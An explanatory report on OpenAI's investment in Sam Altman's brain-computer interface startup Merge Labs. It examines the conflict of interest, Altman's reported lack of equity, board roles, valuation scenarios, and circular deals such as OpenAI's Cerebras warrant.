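# OpenAI's investment in Sam Altman's Merge Labs and the conflict-of-interest questions it raised

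## The January 2026 deal and the people on both sides

Merge Labs is a San Francisco-area company that develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it. It came out of semi-secrecy on 15 January 2026 with about $252 million from investors, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman is on both sides of the deal, as OpenAI's chief executive and one of Merge Labs' six co-founders.

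That position is a conflict of interest, meaning that a person who owes loyalty to one organisation has another interest that could sway their judgment. A conflict can exist without any wrongdoing. The investment is a related-party transaction, which is a deal between a company and its own directors, officers or major owners, or entities tied to them. Such deals can make good sense, since an insider may know the other business better than anyone else does, but the usual worry is whether the price is fair.

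Suppose the chief executive of a furniture maker also co-founds a startup, and the furniture maker invests $2 million in the startup's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to investors. If the two sides value the startup at $8 million before the investment (the pre-money valuation), it is worth $10 million afterwards (the post-money valuation), and the furniture maker owns a fifth of it. At a pre-money valuation of $18 million, the same $2 million would buy only a tenth. The lower valuation is better for the furniture maker and the higher one is better for the startup's founders, so the chief executive has an interest in both.

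### What OpenAI announced and what the press reported

The main first-hand document is OpenAI's short post *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it was "participating in Merge Labs' seed round" and that the two companies would collaborate on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks; a scientific one learns from research data as well as, or instead of, ordinary text. OpenAI said it was interested because BCIs could become a natural way for people to interact with AI, and because the devices will need AI that can work out what a person intends from weak and noisy signals. The post ends with a list of the co-founders, in which Altman comes last, "in a personal capacity". The post omits the amount invested, the valuation, and whether Merge Labs pays for the research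 help.

The funding figures come from journalists. Swetlitz reported a total of US$252 million in the Bloomberg story *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*, whose headline gives the sum in Australian dollars. TechCrunch reported $250 million from an unnamed source, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026); the difference looks like rounding. The other named investors are the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video-game company Valve and has his own brain technology company. Among the major BCI companies, only Elon Musk's Neuralink had ever raised more at one time, according to data from the research firm PitchBook that Swetlitz cited.

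The $252 million raised by Merge Labs came from all the investors together, so any account that credits OpenAI with the whole amount is wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* both noted that OpenAI has not disclosed its share. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, repeated TechCrunch's report that OpenAI wrote the largest check, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was the largest investor in the round. The spokesperson's statement is firmer evidence than an anonymous tip, but it narrows the amount very little. OpenAI could have paid little more than $25 million if ten investors put in similar amounts, or over $200 million if it had only a few small partners.

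Accounts also differ on who led the round. The OpenAI spokesperson named Bain Capital, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East named OpenAI. The spokesperson was in a better position to know, and the largest investor is easy to mistake for the lead because they are usually the same. The lead also usually negotiates the price. If Bain Capital did so here, a firm that Altman does not run helped set the terms on which OpenAI invested, but no one has published an account of those negotiations.

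The valuation is the least certain of the reported terms. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250M seed round led by Sam Altman* gives roughly $850 million and credits Bloomberg and TechCrunch, but Swetlitz wrote in the Bloomberg story that Merge Labs did not disclose a valuation. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* had cited unnamed sources in reporting the same figure as the startup's target. It is also unclear whether the $850 million includes the new money. If it does, and if the whole $252 million bought new shares, the investors as a group own about 30 percent of Merge Labs (252 divided by 850). If $850 million was the pre-money figure, the company was worth about $1.1 billion after the round and the investors' share is closer to 23 percent. OpenAI's portion of the investors' share is unknown.

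### Whose money OpenAI invested

"OpenAI" refers to two organisations. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' financial interests. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation controls the business, and both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) benefits all of humanity.

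The Foundation owns only about 26 percent of the business but controls the board through a special Class N share. It would keep that share even if it sold the rest of its stake, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary asking the federal securities regulator to look at the arrangement. Microsoft came out of the restructuring with about 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Employees and other investors hold most of what is left.

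The investor in Merge Labs was the lower tier, OpenAI Group PBC, according to SiliconANGLE. If it overpaid, all of its owners bear the cost in proportion to their stakes, and roughly a quarter of it falls on a charity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the Foundation's interests at the end of 2025 as about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The whole Merge Labs round, including the part that others paid, comes to about 0.15 percent of that total, but Merge Labs would depend on the money to operate. The deal is too small to do much damage to OpenAI's finances, so the reasons to examine it are loyalty and the precedent it sets for larger deals.

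### The six co-founders

Three of the founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor of chemical and medical engineering at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and much of Merge Labs' early technology came from his laboratory. Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo co-founded Forest Neurotech, a research nonprofit that builds ultrasound devices for imaging the brain. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, an issue of a sponsored investor newsletter, lists Norman as Forest's chief executive and Aflalo as its former chief scientific officer, and says Shapiro has advised Forest. The newsletter also describes Merge Labs as a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as OpenAI's business.

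The other three of Merge Labs' six founders had already worked together at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which verifies people's identity by scanning their eyes. Alex Blania runs World, Sandro Herbig worked on it with him, and Altman co-founded it and has been its major backer.

The fullest account of how the two groups met is in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, for which the journalist Ashlee Vance interviewed every founder except Altman. Blania told Vance that he had become convinced a device of this kind was as important as artificial general intelligence, and that he, Altman and Herbig then questioned scientists across the field and concluded that no existing approach would work. Norman, meanwhile, was thinking about a startup that could take ultrasound beyond Forest. Vance put Altman and Norman in touch around September 2024. SiliconANGLE instead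 describes Merge Labs as having started as an internal project at Forest. Each account may be right about a different half of the company, but in Vance's account Altman was involved early, well before OpenAI announced any investment.

Altman also sits on the board of Merge Labs. The OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that he does so in a personal capacity, meaning that he could stay on if he stopped being OpenAI's chief executive. This does not remove the conflict, and if anything makes it plainer, since he does not hold the seat on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI has a separate right to send a board observer, who normally attends meetings without a vote, and in January 2026 it had not yet chosen one. Merge Labs told Bloomberg that its board consisted only of Altman and the "four other co-founders". OpenAI lists five other co-founders, so either one founder is not a director or one of the counts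 is wrong. On either count, the board at launch had no member from outside the founding group. Merge Labs then had fewer than 50 employees and neither a president nor a chief executive.

### Ultrasound and molecules in place of electrodes

Most BCIs in medical use today depend on electrodes, which surgeons place in or near the brain to detect the electrical activity of neurons. An electrode gets a cleaner signal the closer it sits to the cells, but pushing it deeper risks damage and scarring, and it detects only the neurons around it. Merge Labs wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. The founders told Core Memory that their first line of research combines ultrasound with proteins inside the neurons. The proteins would change in response to what the cell is doing, in a way that ultrasound can detect. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain and, according to Norman,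 still resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. The founders have not explained how they would get the proteins into the neurons. Vance presumed they would use a gene therapy, but noted that none today could spread widely enough through the brain. An early device might sit under the skull, on top of the membrane that covers the brain, and a later one outside the head.

Part of this has worked in animals. Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment in which a computer used ultrasound images of an animal's brain to work out which of eight targets, arranged in a circle, the animal meant to move a cursor to. The average error was under 40 degrees, compared with 90 for random guesses, so the computer could detect the intended direction, but only roughly. Unlike other systems, it did not need recalibrating each day. In August 2025, Altman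 told reporters he wanted to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", which is far beyond what this experiment achieved.

Merge Labs plans to start with medical trials and later move on to the general public. Blania told Core Memory that it would "probably take many years", but *Nature* reported that the technology was still decades off, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rival, Bridge Neurotech, appeared in October 2026 while Merge Labs was still building its interface. Bridge Neurotech also reads the brain with ultrasound, and its founder, Will Biederman, is another co-founder of Forest Neurotech. It launched with $13.5 million, about a nineteenth of what Merge Labs had raised, and was already enrolling volunteers for its first human study. Merge Labs has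 no product or revenue and is years away from either, so outsiders have almost no basis for checking the price OpenAI paid.

### The first reports, in 2025

The name goes back to a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote about "the merge", the moment when humans and machines join. The company was first reported in August 2025, in the *Financial Times* article that also gave the $850 million target. According to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival*, three people with direct knowledge of the project said that most of the money would come from OpenAI's ventures team, and that Altman would co-found the company with Blania but not invest in it himself. The summary mistakenly credits the *Financial Post* and describes World as a company that OpenAI backs, when the backer was Altman. The second mistake is easy to make, because Altman funds some companies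 himself and runs another that funds more, but it matters here because the conflict of interest lies in the difference between his investments and OpenAI's.

Sources' *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs* reported in October 2025 that Shapiro had joined and was playing a leading part in talks with investors. The talks were still going on, and Merge Labs expected to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from OpenAI and others. The article also predicted that Altman would be chairman with no day-to-day role, as he already was at Tools for Humanity.

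Most of this proved correct. OpenAI did invest, it was the largest investor, and the total was in the predicted range. Without the size of OpenAI's investment, it is impossible to tell whether the company supplied most of the money, as the August report said it would. The January announcements confirmed that Altman was a co-founder and a director but did not mention the title of chairman. The report that he would not invest is still the best-known statement about his finances in Merge Labs, but it concerns only cash. Founders commonly receive shares for starting a company and pay almost nothing for them, so a founder who invests no money can still own a large part of the business.

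## What Altman stands to gain from Merge Labs

A founder usually gains from an investment because it raises the value of his shares. According to the best available reporting, Altman has no shares in Merge Labs. If that is right, he still has a conflict of interest, but it comes more from loyalty and ambition than from money, and it casts doubt on different parts of the deal than a financial stake would.

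### Whether he owns shares

When OpenAI announced the deal in January 2026, some journalists described Merge Labs as Altman's own company, typically in headlines like TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*. Business Today (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "also" signed agreements with companies Altman "personally owns or chairs", such as the nuclear companies Helion and Oklo, which puts Merge Labs in the same group. Neither phrase is evidence that he owns shares in Merge Labs. The possessive may mean only that he started the company, and a person can chair a company without owning any of it.

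On 16 April 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of Altman's outside interests by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, which the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter to Altman the following month. Business Today's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), reported that Altman is on the Merge Labs board but "holds no equity in the company". Arbiterz's *Sam Altman’s Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns* covers much of the same material but lists Merge Labs among the startups in which his venture network has stakes.

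The April report that Altman has no equity in Merge Labs is better supported than Arbiterz's claim, which is unattributed. The *Journal*'s reporters were investigating Altman's holdings, and a stake in Merge Labs would have strengthened their story, so they had no reason to play one down. Their finding also fits the *Financial Times* report of August 2025 that he would not invest. Still, the evidence is thin. Business Today does not identify the *Journal*'s source, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's shares.

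A court document gives a little more support. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) named all nine, and Merge Labs is not one of them. But the list gives values as of 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced the investment, so it may omit companies whose deals came later.

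Altman could also have received shares since April. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which covers only part of the industry's fundraising, listed no Merge Labs round after the first as of its last check in late November. That is weak evidence that he received none, because a company can grant shares to a director without raising money.

### What "no equity" might leave out

Equity usually means shares that someone already owns. A founder could truthfully say he has none while holding options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. If the company became more valuable, he could buy shares at the old price and profit from the difference. He could also have been promised shares on a later date or after an event such as a stock market listing.

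Shares that other people or entities hold are also relevant, and such holdings can apparently go unreported for some time. Altman has made many of his investments through Hydrazine Capital, a firm he founded. When he was 38, The Information reported that he had made around 400 investments and that Hydrazine also invested money for other people, including Peter Thiel. Hydrazine has since become his family office, a private firm that manages a family's wealth. According to Business Today, Altman's husband invested through Hydrazine in the rocket maker Stoke Space, and the *Journal* was the first to report this, months after Altman had proposed that OpenAI take control of Stoke.

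Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but he has a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Business Today wrote that he has "no direct equity" in OpenAI and "no equity" in Merge Labs. That might mean he has no indirect interest in Merge Labs either, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one word in a summary of another newspaper's article.

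No journalist has reported whether the April statement covers options, promised shares, or stakes held through Hydrazine or relatives. There is also no good evidence that Altman has any of these interests.

Altman's potential gain would be modest relative to his wealth. If the reported $850 million was the value after the round, the shares that the investors did not buy would be worth about $598 million. If the six founders split them equally and set nothing aside for employees, each would have close to $100 million on paper. *Forbes* estimates Altman's wealth at about $4 billion, according to Reuters, so that stake would add about 2.5 percent. He could make use of the shares without selling them, since he has already pledged shares in other startups as security for a JPMorgan line of credit and used the credit to make more investments.

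Shares in Merge Labs would give Altman a clear financial interest, and OpenAI's money would advance that interest by paying for the research and helping to set a high price for the company. Without shares, options or some substitute, he gains nothing personally from a higher price, which removes part of the worry that he would get OpenAI to overpay. He might still want OpenAI to invest when it should not, or to invest more than it should.

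### The board seat

A director has a duty of loyalty, so he must put the company's interests ahead of his own when he acts for it. Altman owes this duty to both Merge Labs and OpenAI, whose board he rejoined in 2024 (Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*). Owing loyalty to both sides of a deal makes him a dual fiduciary, which can lead a court to examine the deal more closely.

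Altman's board seat is a financial interest only if Merge Labs pays him for it. No one has reported any pay, but startups often give outside directors stock options, so it matters whether "no equity" also rules out options. Whether or not he is paid, OpenAI's money helps him do the job, because a young laboratory with no revenue depends on outside funding.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Swetlitz that the company has the right to send an observer to the Merge Labs board. This might protect OpenAI a little, because an observer could report back on what the board discussed, which Altman, as a director in a personal capacity, has no obligation to do. An OpenAI employee might hesitate to report anything that reflected badly on Altman, their own chief executive. Someone who answered to OpenAI's independent directors would be in a stronger position to report it.

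A chief executive normally makes most of a company's decisions under the board's supervision. Merge Labs launched without a chief executive, as Swetlitz also reported first-hand, so the founders presumably settled the larger questions among themselves, and a founder with a board seat probably had more influence than an ordinary director would. The *Financial Times* reported that Altman would have no day-to-day role, but he could still have a say in what the company worked on and which investors it accepted.

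### Reputation

*Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Altman said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark.

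He was talking about OpenAI, and people can misjudge their own motives. But if he meant it, Merge Labs' success would give him something he wants even if he owned none of the company, because he would be a founder of the company that joined human brains to computers. This interest is not financial, although a good reputation makes it easier to raise money for the next company. OpenAI's investment serves this interest by paying for staff and equipment, and probably also by making the startup more credible to other investors and to scientists it wants to hire.

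### The rivalry with Musk

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, a year after he and Altman co-founded OpenAI. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 after clashing with Altman and started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. By the time OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit. At the trial in May 2026, he sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, according to Reuters. Ashlee Vance predicted in Core Memory that Merge Labs would add to Altman's "beef with Musk".

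OpenAI's money clearly helps Altman compete with Musk, though a wish to beat Musk is not a financial interest. PL Neuro counts about $1.24 billion in funding for Musk's Neuralink since 2017, roughly five times what Merge Labs has raised. Without OpenAI, its largest investor, Merge Labs would have been further behind.

However, OpenAI has its own reasons to compete with Musk. If people someday use AI through brain interfaces, OpenAI would not want to depend on a device made by the owner of a rival AI company. A chief executive who had never met Musk might also have recommended a BCI investment. The rivalry is a conflict of interest only if it made Altman keener on the deal than OpenAI's interests justified, and outsiders have no direct evidence of whether it did.

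Altman may even stand to gain more from Neuralink's success than from Merge Labs'. Swetlitz and *OpenAI, cofounder Sam Altman to take on Neuralink with new startup* (Levingston, Hammond and Fontanella-Khan, 2025) both note that he once invested in Neuralink, but neither specifies how much or whether he has sold. Neuralink raised money at a $9 billion valuation in 2025. If Altman kept his shares, he owns part of a Merge Labs competitor and, according to the April account, no part of Merge Labs itself.

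### His belief in a "merge"

Altman was interested in joining people to machines long before Merge Labs existed. According to Gizmodo, he noted in a 2017 essay that most predictions for the merge fell between 2025 and 2075, but argued that it had already begun because social media algorithms were influencing how people think and feel. The Debrief quoted his view that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He wrote that people might turn out to be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is a simple program that starts a more powerful one). He thought it better to work out "what a successful merge looks like".

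Altman returned to the subject in a 2025 blog post, suggesting that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might arrive soon. Vance wrote in January 2026 that Altman had been telling him privately for at least three years about a secret search for a BCI that would work from outside the head. By that account, the search began by early 2023, well over a year before Vance introduced Altman to Sumner Norman.

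OpenAI said it invested because BCIs could become a natural way to use AI, which is close to what Altman has thought for years. That belief is not a financial interest, and companies normally hire chief executives partly for their beliefs. Altman may have persuaded his colleagues with a good argument, or the company may have adopted a personal project of his because he was in charge.

It would help to know whether OpenAI looked at other BCI companies before choosing Merge Labs. There were many, including Synchron and Precision Neuroscience, and some had already tested devices in patients. OpenAI may have compared them, but its post about the investment does not mention a comparison. Altman spent years looking for a particular kind of device and then co-founded a company to build it, so he is badly placed to judge whether a competitor would be the better investment.

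### His business partners

There is no report that Alex Blania or Sandro Herbig, Altman's partners from Tools for Humanity, gave up the Merge Labs shares a founder usually receives. If they have shares, OpenAI's investment may have made both considerably richer on paper, even if it didn't increase Altman's wealth.

This is a financial interest for them and only an indirect one for Altman, but he has reasons to want them to do well. For instance, helping a valued partner with another company might make it easier to keep him at Tools for Humanity. Nobody has reported that this was a motive, and Blania's description of his own enthusiasm for BCIs suggests he needed little encouragement. But conflict-of-interest policies often cover benefits to close associates as well as to the decision-maker, because a person may do a favour for a friend or partner that he would not do for himself.

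### Whether a founder without shares has much to gain

There are reasonable grounds for worrying less about this deal. Altman has over $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, including a $1.7 billion stake in Helion. If he wanted to use OpenAI to make himself richer, he had much better opportunities than a startup in which he apparently owns nothing. Taking no shares may have been an attempt to keep his own money out of the decision. OpenAI also publicly named him as a co-founder on the day it announced the investment, and Bain Capital and Gabe Newell invested too.

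This answers the accusation that Altman was enriching himself, provided "no equity" means what it appears to mean, but it leaves the problem of divided loyalty. Suppose the head of a school is also the unpaid chair of a local football club that will close unless the school rents its pitch. He makes no money either way, but he would hate to see the club close because he has put years into it and his friends work there. The school's governors would be right to have someone else decide whether to rent the pitch, even if he is honest and the pitch is good.

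Two people with direct knowledge of the plans told Levingston and colleagues in August 2025 that Altman had "encouraged the investment" by OpenAI. "Encouraged" could mean anything from a friendly remark to a sustained campaign. The sources were anonymous, and the talks were at an early stage. But if the report is right, Altman favoured the deal before OpenAI had agreed to it, while he was helping to start the company that would get the money.

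When a founder owns shares, a careful board should look most closely at the price. If he owns none and the conflict is one of loyalty, the bigger questions are whether OpenAI should have invested in a BCI company at all, how much it should have put in, and how much of its researchers' time Merge Labs should get. Selling or giving away shares can remove a financial conflict, but not one that comes from friendship or a long-held ambition. To address that kind of conflict, Altman could leave the Merge Labs board, or OpenAI could keep him out of every decision about the company, including informal ones.

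### No direct equity in OpenAI either

Companies usually pay their chief executives partly in shares, so that an executive who wastes the company's money loses some of his own. They also tend to restrict executives' outside investments. OpenAI paid Altman $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today, and has never given him direct equity, an arrangement that dates from its origins as a nonprofit. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it.

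Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in September 2024 that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg had reported that the company was considering giving him 7 percent, worth about $10 billion at the time. Altman denied there were plans for a "giant equity stake", and board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed equity for him but made no decision. Two years later, Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he still had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator. He called turning down the stock a mistake and said that having none had been a "trust-destroying thing".

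Altman told the same interviewer that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price after a stock market listing. Holding no shares makes that promise easier for him to keep, because he would lose no money if the price fell, but it also means he would lose none if he had OpenAI make a bad investment.

The effect on a deal the size of Merge Labs is small. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). That is about 3.5 percent of the $850 billion valuation at which OpenAI reportedly hoped to go public. If OpenAI overpaid for its Merge Labs shares by $50 million, Altman's portion of the loss would be close to nothing. Brockman's would be about $1.8 million, which he would hardly notice because it is less than a hundredth of one percent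 of his stake.

Altman's lack of OpenAI equity matters much more when he owns a large part of the company OpenAI is dealing with. A chief executive with most of his wealth in OpenAI would have a reason to refuse if a supplier he partly owned asked for too much, because he could lose more through his OpenAI shares than he gained from the supplier. Altman has a stake in Helion but no OpenAI shares to give him that reason. He apparently owns no shares in Merge Labs, so his finances give him little reason to favour either it or OpenAI.

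## How value could circulate between OpenAI and Merge Labs

Some journalists called the investment circular almost as soon as OpenAI announced it. Bowden wrote of OpenAI's "circular investment", and Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, said it added to an "increasingly circular web of deals" around the company. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* mentions a "feedback loop" between OpenAI's software and brain hardware and a debate over "the ethics of circular AI investments". None of the three articles explains what makes the deal circular, and people use the word in two ways that raise different worries.

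In business reporting, a circular deal is usually one in which a company gives another company money or business and expects it to come back as revenue, users or a higher valuation. Suppose a brewery lends a struggling pub $50,000, and the pub spends $30,000 of it on the brewery's beer. The brewery's sales go up by $30,000, but the brewery supplied that money, so its sales overstate the demand for its beer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) uses "circular" in roughly this sense. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's top investors, had set up Thrive Holdings to buy businesses that could benefit from AI. OpenAI then took a stake in Thrive Holdings and planned to place its own teams inside those businesses.

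In the other meaning, a deal is circular because the same person is on both sides of it. For example, the brewery's manager might have the brewery invest in a pub he owns, and the money may never return to the brewery. Bowden and Padmanabhan probably meant this, since both mentioned Altman's role in Merge Labs just before using the word. Each kind of circularity is worth checking for separately, because circular trade can mislead investors even if no executive has a personal interest in it, and a chief executive can steer money to another company he owns even if the two companies don't trade.

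### The loop, step by step

In a full loop, OpenAI would supply cash and AI models, which would help Merge Labs raise more money at a higher valuation. Merge Labs would then build a device that gives people a new way to use OpenAI's products. As people used the device, OpenAI would earn revenue and its Merge Labs shares would become more valuable.

OpenAI has supplied cash to Merge Labs but has not disclosed how much. As of January 2026, it had only promised to work on models, writing that it "will collaborate" on them. Hypebeast reported that OpenAI also planned to provide AI operating systems, but OpenAI had written only that brain-computer interfaces would benefit from such systems.

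OpenAI could benefit from its collaboration with Merge Labs long before there is a device. If Merge Labs buys models or computing time from OpenAI, part of the investment would return as revenue. OpenAI might also learn something useful from the joint research, for instance if the two companies train a model on recordings from Merge Labs' experiments. Neither company has announced whether Merge Labs pays for OpenAI's help or who will own what they build together. The models may also not help much, because some of the hardest problems, such as getting proteins into neurons throughout the brain, need years of laboratory work regardless of the software.

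The second step has barely begun. Merge Labs has had no reported funding round since its first, so no new investor is known to have paid a higher price because of OpenAI's backing, and OpenAI has no visible gain on its shares.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's name added to the price of the first round. Merge Labs' rival Bridge Neurotech raised only $13.5 million, which suggests that famous backers were worth a lot. But investors have also put large sums into BCI companies with no reported tie to OpenAI. Precision Neuroscience, which makes brain implants, raised $250 million in September 2026 at a valuation of just over $1 billion, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *'The brain can recover'* (Dina, 2026). Science Corporation raised $230 million in March and another $400 million in November, according to PL Neuro.

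Merge Labs differs from Precision mainly in how early it raised so much money. According to PL Neuro's records, Precision started with rounds of $12 million and $41 million, and took five years to raise one as large as Merge Labs' first. Investors were clearly willing to fund BCIs in general, but the scientists' reputations, Altman's record of raising money and OpenAI's backing could each help explain why they gave Merge Labs so much unusually early.

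OpenAI could also complete the second step alone. If it bought more Merge Labs shares in a later round at twice the price, the shares it already held would double in value on paper, even if no outsider had become more optimistic about the company. A higher valuation would be more believable if a new investor with no tie to Altman or OpenAI negotiated it.

The third step is years away, and Merge Labs plans to start with patients. A device that restored a patient's speech would be a great medical success, but it would bring OpenAI very few users. The loop would matter commercially only if many healthy people wanted the device and could afford it. Core Memory estimated that making enough of a suitable gene therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. Merge Labs might find a cheaper method, or a way to do without gene therapy, but it hasn't announced one.

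Even a popular device might not complete the fourth step. Neither company has announced that Merge Labs must use OpenAI's models in its products. A device that worked with any AI system would probably appeal to more buyers, and Merge Labs could make money by letting OpenAI's competitors bid for a place on it. OpenAI would then still profit as a shareholder, but no more than an investor with the same number of shares and no AI business.

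The shares alone could be valuable. If OpenAI invested $100 million at a post-money valuation of $850 million, it would own 11.8 percent of Merge Labs. If the company were later worth $8.5 billion and had issued no new shares, that stake would be worth $1 billion. But a company with years of research ahead of it will almost certainly need to issue more shares. If new investors ended up owning half of Merge Labs, OpenAI's stake would fall to 5.9 percent, worth $500 million at the same $8.5 billion valuation.

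Very little of that would reach Altman, whose only known financial interest in OpenAI is the small one he has through Y Combinator.

### What the price meant for investors and founders

The $850 million valuation is unconfirmed and may or may not include the new money, so the table below covers both cases. Both assume the whole $252 million bought new shares and leave out any shares Merge Labs set aside for employees.

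| | If $850 million is post-money | If $850 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $598 million | $850 million |
| Value after the round | $850 million | $1,102 million |
| All investors' combined share | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| Share bought by each $100 million | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Share left to a founder who had 10% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| Value of that founder's shares | $59.8 million | $85.0 million |
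| Value for a founder with no shares | $0 | $0 |

The founder who had 10 percent ends up with a smaller percentage in both versions, because the company issues new shares to the investors. But his shares are always worth a tenth of the pre-money valuation, so every extra $100 million on that valuation makes him $10 million richer on paper. In this example, the higher price gives the founder another $25.2 million and reduces the investors' stake in Merge Labs by 6.8 percentage points.

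If Altman owns no shares in Merge Labs, as the *Journal* reportedly found, he did not benefit from the company's valuation, whatever price OpenAI paid. Any co-founders who own shares did.

The founder's stake could also turn out to be worth less than $59.8 million or $85 million. Merge Labs has not published its investment terms, but startup investors usually receive preferred shares, which normally entitle them to get their money back before the founders get anything. Under such terms, if another company bought Merge Labs for $252 million, the investors could take the whole sum, leaving the founders' shares worthless.

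### Cerebras, a more circular deal

OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker Cerebras is a much better example of circular trade. Cerebras makes AI chips the size of a silicon wafer, which run trained models unusually fast. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electricity it uses) from Cerebras, with an option on another 1,250. Reuters called it a $10 billion deal in its report on the Musk trial, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cerebras had put the value at more than $20 billion in a filing the month before. The company's own figure is better evidence, and it is about 39 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million.

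OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion and received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras disclosed the terms in the prospectus for its May 2026 stock market listing. The warrant covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI could buy all of them for about $334. At the offering price of $185 a share, they would be worth about $6.2 billion.

OpenAI gets the right to buy the shares in stages:

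- It earned about 4.5 million of them in January 2026 by making the loan. They would be worth $825 million at the listing price.
- It earns about 5.6 million more when Cerebras' market value passes $40 billion, using a 30-day average share price, or when OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever comes first.
- It earns the remaining 23.4 million as the delivery dates for the computing capacity arrive, and will receive all of them only if it takes up the whole option and buys 2,000 megawatts in total.

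The warrant works like a rebate that Cerebras pays in shares. OpenAI's orders make Cerebras more valuable and also earn OpenAI a stake in the company. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can get much of its potential stake without spending the full $20 billion. Cerebras may also repay OpenAI's loan in computing capacity instead of cash, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays that way.

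The circular arrangement gives OpenAI a reason to promote Cerebras. The Information reported that Altman, in a video promoting the listing, called the company's chips "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now". At the listing price, Cerebras was worth roughly $40 billion, almost exactly the threshold in the warrant, so a small, lasting rise in the share price would release another $1 billion of shares to OpenAI.

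However, OpenAI also uses what it buys from Cerebras, whose chips already run one of OpenAI's coding products. OpenAI's customers judge whether the extra speed is worth it. The danger is mostly for Cerebras' other shareholders, who could mistake one customer's orders for broad demand. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that losing some of OpenAI's business would harm the company.

Altman also has a personal stake in Cerebras. Reuters, using the court list of his holdings, reported that it was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. That was before the company's stock market listing, so later figures may be higher. Even if the stake had grown tenfold, it would be worth only about half a percent of OpenAI's warrant. Greg Brockman has owned Cerebras shares too, including at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly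 $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Both men therefore had a personal reason to favour Cerebras.

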